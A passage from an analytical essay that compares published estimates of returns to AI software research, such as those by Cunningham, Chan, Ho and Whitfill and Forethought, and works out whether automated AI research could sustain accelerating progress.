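If labour and computing are complements, s shrinks as the automated workforce grows, and the formula describes only the beginning.

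### A threshold for each number

The threshold column in this table gives the value the reported number would have to exceed for progress to accelerate under full automation with fixed computers.

| Estimate | Input | Output | Reported | Method | Threshold | Missing quantity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bloom and colleagues, US economy | Research spending divided by a skilled wage | US productivity | β = 3.1 with λ = 1 | Fall in research productivity | None for AI software | Link from productivity to AI research labour |
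| GATE | Spending on software research | Software efficiency | λ = 0.14 | Chess λ times a money-to-labour factor | 0.11/(sκ) | s and κ |
| Erdil and colleagues, chess | Tests of changes | Runtime efficiency | r = 0.83 | Fit to a dated series | 1 if tests rise in proportion to AI labour | How tests depend on developers and computers |
| Erdil and colleagues, vision | Authors | Training efficiency | r = 1.44 | One growth rate and a prior | 1/(sκ) if authors track composite effort | Growth of computing for experiments, s and κ |
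| Erdil and colleagues, reinforcement learning | Authors | Sample efficiency | r = 1.58 | One growth rate and a prior | Unknown | Computing per attempt |
| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI | Staff and computing | Training efficiency | r = 0.96 | Ratio of growth rates | 1/(sκ) | κ, a measured s and outside research |
| Forethought | Research labour | Software, in equivalent AI copies | r = 1.2 | Vision estimate with five adjustments | 1 | A historical record in this unit |
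| Cunningham and colleagues | Composite effort | Training efficiency | r = 1 | Ratio of growth rates | 1/(sκ) | Response of research effort to capability |
| Chan and colleagues | Published research in three AI subfields | Software quality | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | Average of earlier estimates | r above 1/(sκ) if publications track composite effort | s and κ |

In GATE, β is 0.32 and 1 per cent more spending buys 0.35 per cent more labour. If labour is the only input and κ is 1, progress accelerates when λ for spending exceeds 0.35 × 0.32, or 0.11. The reported λ of 0.14 is 1.25 times this threshold. Under the same assumptions, the threshold for r is 1, so the r of 1.39 implied by Chan and colleagues' exponents is 1.39 times its threshold. The r is about ten times the λ, but its ratio to its threshold is only 11 per cent higher.

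Forethought's 1.2 can be compared with Cunningham and colleagues' 1 in the same way. If we assume a labour share of one third and a κ of 1, Cunningham and colleagues' estimate converts to a feedback strength of 0.33. Forethought's 1.2 is already a feedback strength, and it is 3.6 times as high. Forethought's median assumptions correspond to a λ of 0.6, a β of 0.25 and a labour share of 0.5. Its composite return is therefore 0.6/0.25 = 2.4 in its own unit. Because Forethought takes κ to be 2, this is equivalent to 1.2 in units of training efficiency.

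The two composite returns therefore differ by a factor of 1.2. The higher labour share contributes another factor of 1.5, and the higher κ contributes a factor of 2. Most of the disagreement is about how better software adds to research, and past data on returns cannot settle that question.

### The loop as it stands in 2026

Two papers from September 2026 appear to contradict each other. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the feedback is currently too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, while Chan and colleagues describe how progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

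Cunningham and colleagues multiply three elasticities: their return of 1, the response of capability to training efficiency (6.5), and the response of research effort to capability, which they know least about. The feedback loop sustains itself if the product exceeds 1, which happens if an extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index increases research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so this condition would be met if switching to the newer model made Anthropic's research more than about 15 per cent more productive.

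For a rough idea of the actual figure, they use a survey. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's coding agent. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, that is ln 4/16, or about 9 per cent per point, and the feedback strength is

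1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56.

To reach 1, the gain over the same 16 points would have had to be almost twelvefold.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high, which would make 0.56 too high as well. But other parts of the calculation could be too low. Each row below changes one assumption.

| Change | Feedback strength |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 0.56 |
| Gain of 1.4-fold to 2-fold, from METR's survey of technical workers | 0.14 to 0.28 |
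| Gain of 8-fold, the rise in merged lines of code per Anthropic engineer since 2024 | 0.84 |
| Fourfold gain applies to labour only, with a labour share of one third | 0.19 |
| The whole gain came from the last 8 of the 16 points | 1.13 |
| Research effort grows 5-fold a year instead of 3-fold | 0.38 |
| Training efficiency grows 6.3-fold a year instead of 3-fold | 0.95 |
| Training efficiency grows 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold | 1.18 |

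Both rates for training efficiency have some support. Tenfold is the best guess in Epoch AI's 2026 essay, and 6.3-fold corresponds to a doubling every 4.5 months, the starting rate that Chan and colleagues use. An analyst who raises the training efficiency rate should also check the 6.5, which comes from comparing the index scores of models trained with different amounts of computing. Models trained with more computing tend to be newer and have better algorithms. Unless the comparison separates the effects of computing and algorithms, some of the algorithms' contribution is counted as computing's, and 6.5 is too high.

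Averaging over 16 points may also hide a recent rise in the response of research effort. If the whole gain came in the last nine points, the loop would already be at its threshold. The survey and the score may also not match, because the survey was published with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. If the relevant difference in scores was 20 points, the feedback strength is 0.45.

Productivity surveys mostly measure labour. Cunningham and colleagues note that research output rises by less than people's productivity on their own tasks, because labour is only one input to research. With a labour share of one third, a fourfold gain in labour multiplies composite effort by 4^(1/3), or 1.59, and the feedback strength is 0.19.

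They also describe a way to estimate the uncertain term without a survey. Suppose effective AI labour is C^γ × K, where C is capability, K is the computing used to run AI researchers, and γ (gamma) measures the value of greater capability relative to more copies. One per cent more capability then has the same effect as γ per cent more copies. If the company minimises its costs, 1 per cent more copies raises research effort by s per cent, where s is the fraction of the research budget spent on copies. The response of effort to capability is therefore γ × s.

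With their range for γ, 0.15 to 0.3, the share needed for a feedback strength of 1 is between 51 and 103 per cent. At the lower value of γ, the loop could not sustain itself even if the company spent its whole budget on running AI. Cunningham and colleagues have no data on the share but think it is still low compared with the shares of staff and experiments. If it is 10 per cent, the feedback strength is between 0.10 and 0.20. This range includes the 0.19 from treating the survey as a measure of labour, though neither estimate is based on good data.

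### From partial to full automation

Chan and colleagues calculate what happens once AI does all the research, so they leave out present productivity gains. To apply Cunningham and colleagues' return to the same situation, we replace the response they inferred from the survey with s × κ. If labour is the only input and κ is 1, their return of 1 gives a feedback strength of 1, and progress continues at a constant exponential rate. With κ still 1 but a labour share of one third, the feedback strength is one third, and progress slows down.

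The estimated strength of today's partly automated loop (0.56) is higher than that of a fully automated one (0.33) because the 0.56 treats a gain in labour as if it were a gain in all inputs. When both calculations use the same labour share, the strength rises from 0.19 today to 0.33 with full automation.

The loop could be stronger while AI is taking over people's tasks than afterwards, because effective labour can grow much faster than software improves during that transition. Suppose effective labour rose a thousandfold, as in a move from thousands of human researchers to millions of automated ones, while the index rose by 20 points. Effective labour would then grow by 35 per cent per point, and with a return of 1 and a labour share of one third, the average feedback strength would be 0.75. If the same change took only 10 points, the average would be 1.5. Once no human tasks were left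 to take over, the strength would fall back to 0.33.

The transition to full automation may be quick. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 1 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26 per cent in August. A measurement of the loop in those months could overstate its strength after full automation, even if it understated its strength a few months later.

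### Labour and computing in the tenfold speed-up

Changing the labour share in Chan and colleagues' calculation has a large effect. If computing is also an input and labour's share is one third, their λ of 1.40 becomes 0.47 for labour alone. Their β is 1.01, so λ − β becomes −0.54 and each doubling takes 46 per cent longer than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months in both cases, nine doublings take about 17 months in the original calculation and more than 23 years in the modified one.

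This correction, like Ho and Whitfill's cut to a third, assumes that published research tracks composite effort. Chan and colleagues mention computing as a possible bottleneck, and their tenfold speed-up depends on no other bottlenecks emerging. But a Cobb-Douglas index produces the slowdown even without a strict bottleneck. The automated workforce can always raise effort further, but not by enough to prevent the slowdown.

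The next table puts both papers' returns through the same formula for full automation.

| Labour share | κ | Feedback strength with r = 1 | Feedback strength with r = 1.39 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.39 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.39 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.92 |

Choosing between the two returns changes the result by a factor of 1.39, while the choices of labour share and κ change it threefold.

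### Evidence on proportional research labour

Chan and colleagues assume a κ of 1, which also requires that additional AI researchers be useful. METR tested this on a small scale in an experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. METR compared the further progress gained from extra spending on agents with that gained from extra spending on people.

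The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Progress by human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up, according to interviews with them, and its returns diminished much more slowly. If this holds for AI research in general, running twice as many copies of today's agents produces much less than twice as much research, so runtime efficiency adds little to the feedback loop.

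The evidence is narrow, since the agents' results come from a single run on one task. Contributors had already improved NanoGPT's training many times, so few easy gains may have remained. The experiment also held the agents' ability constant. A more capable agent might keep finding improvements after the present ones stop, and then training efficiency would matter more than the number of copies. The result weakens the case for a loop based on running more copies, but it does not determine κ for better models.

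### Where the two papers still differ

The papers agree on the present state of the loop. Chan and colleagues, citing Cunningham and colleagues, say that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold. They also say that a self-sustaining acceleration is necessary for the intelligence explosion they describe. They rightly do not call it sufficient, since with a feedback strength of 1.01, progress would accelerate, but far too slowly to compress years of advances into months.

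The difference between returns of 1 and 1.39 is small compared with the uncertainty. Two of the three intervals behind the 1.39 figure include 1. The choice of which research to count as part of the field could also account for the whole difference. If counting slower-growing research outside the AI companies lowered the yearly growth of total effort from the threefold that Cunningham and colleagues assume to 2.2-fold, their estimate of the return would also be 1.39.

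Ho and Whitfill give residual connections as an example of such outside help. These connections let information skip layers of a network. Language models commonly use them, but the design drew heavily on work in computer vision, and a count of language-model papers leaves out that work. But they also note that ideas from outside the leading companies may be less useful, because researchers elsewhere can't test them at the largest scale.

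Chan and colleagues give more weight to ways round a shortage of computing, while Cunningham and colleagues emphasise ways the loop could weaken as it runs. In one of the Cunningham models, AI speeds up only some parts of training. Suppose a training run has two necessary parts that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only the second. At first, a 1 per cent gain in the second part raises overall efficiency by 0.5 per cent. Once the second part is ten times as efficient, the same gain adds only 0.09 per cent. Overall efficiency can at most double, however much the second part improves.

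A loop of this kind could start with a feedback strength above 1 and still stop early. Chan and colleagues' calculation rules this out by holding the exponents constant, although elsewhere in the paper they discuss tasks that resist automation. They expect fast enough automation to overcome such tasks, citing a theoretical result by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, but that result covers research on hardware as well as software.

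### Why r does not determine the speed

Even if both papers used the same r, their forecasts of speed could differ greatly, because speed depends on λ − β. Under full automation, with labour as the only input and κ at 1, progress becomes ten times as fast after log₂ 10/(λ − β) doublings. Solving the law also gives the time this takes:

time = first doubling time × 0.9/(1 − 2^(−(λ−β))).

The pairs in the table all have nearly the same r. The first doubling takes 4.5 months in each case.

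| λ | β | r | λ − β | Doublings until progress is ten times as fast | Efficiency gain by then | Months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 0.39 | 8.5 | 370-fold | 17 |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 0.28 | 11.9 | 3,700-fold | 23 |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | 1.40 | 0.17 | 19.5 | 760,000-fold | 36 |
| 0.40 | 0.29 | 1.38 | 0.11 | 30.2 | 1.2 billion-fold | 55 |

Chan and colleagues use the first pair. With the last pair, the same speed-up takes more than three times as long and requires a billionfold improvement in software instead of a 370-fold one. The larger improvement may matter more than the delay, because software may run out of room to improve. Forethought guesses that, after full automation, software could become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient before it reaches its limits. A 370-fold gain is well below even the low end of that range, but a billionfold gain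 could exceed the limit.

The first pair is also the least plausible of the four. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers immediately makes progress 2.6 times as fast, so researchers would be more productive working side by side than alone. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 on research input unrealistic. They attribute such estimates to a lack of data and hope that the ratio is still usable. Chan and colleagues' conclusion that progress accelerates depends only on the ratio, but their figure of 17 months depends on the individual exponents.

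Their calculation also starts from today's pace, although progress could jump when a much larger automated workforce replaces the human one. Forethought treats this jump separately. In its scenario, AI multiplies research labour 900-fold, and Forethought expects progress to become between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. Applying a λ of 1.40 to the same increase would make progress about 13,700 times as fast and shorten the first doubling from 4.5 months to a quarter of an hour.

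No experiment could finish in that time, so a λ of 1.40 cannot hold for a sudden increase in labour of this size. Starting the calculation from today's pace avoids this problem but leaves out any initial jump. If everything in Chan and colleagues' calculation ran eight times as fast from the start, as in Forethought's median case, the further tenfold speed-up would take about two months.

Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative to the Jones law, by the economist Phil Trammell, that limits such jumps. In his version, existing software and new research effort are complements, so the software researchers start with limits how quickly they can improve it, however many of them start work at once. Ho and Whitfill note that this version is harder to estimate from data.

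### Changes in definition from paper to paper

Some definitions changed as later papers reused the estimates. Erdil and colleagues counted the different people who had published on computer vision and deep learning. Forethought restates their result as the number of times training efficiency doubled each time the "researcher population" doubled. It also labels the result, 1.4, as a return to cognitive labour, which in its own model already includes the labour share, whereas Erdil and colleagues' 1.44 is the plain ratio λ/β for authors. If the number of authors tracked composite effort, Forethought's labour share of 0.5 would reduce 1.4 to 0.7 before any of its adjustments. Forethought instead accounts for fixed computing later, by lowering its estimate from 4 to 3.

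It is unclear whether Ho and Whitfill's estimates use papers or authors as the research input. Ho and Whitfill write that they count papers, which gives more weight to researchers who publish more, but Chan and colleagues say that Ho and Whitfill counted authors. Ho and Whitfill also call counting papers the approach of earlier work, although Erdil and colleagues counted authors. The two counts give the same r only if papers per author are constant. If the number of authors doubles every 13 months and papers per author rise by 10 per cent a year, an r of 1.39 for papers is equivalent to about 1.6 for authors.

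The condition for self-sustaining acceleration can also mean different things. Early in their paper, Cunningham and colleagues say that studies of software, including the one by Erdil and colleagues, find that this condition does not hold without additional feedback loops. There, the condition is that β is negative, and it applies to research with a constant amount of human labour. A reader who took it to mean r > 1 would conclude that those studies had found returns below 1. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues' median β is 0.99, so the condition on β fails, but their median r is 1.44, which is above 1.

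Chan and colleagues also go slightly further than their source when they write that gains from newer systems are "likely approaching that threshold". They cite Cunningham and colleagues, whose version of 15 September 2026 says that the feedback appears to be strengthening and that an acceleration in the near future is possible. Chan and colleagues date the paper July 2026, so they may have relied on an earlier version. A feedback loop that strengthens from 0.19 to 0.33 is approaching 1, but it could level off long before reaching it.
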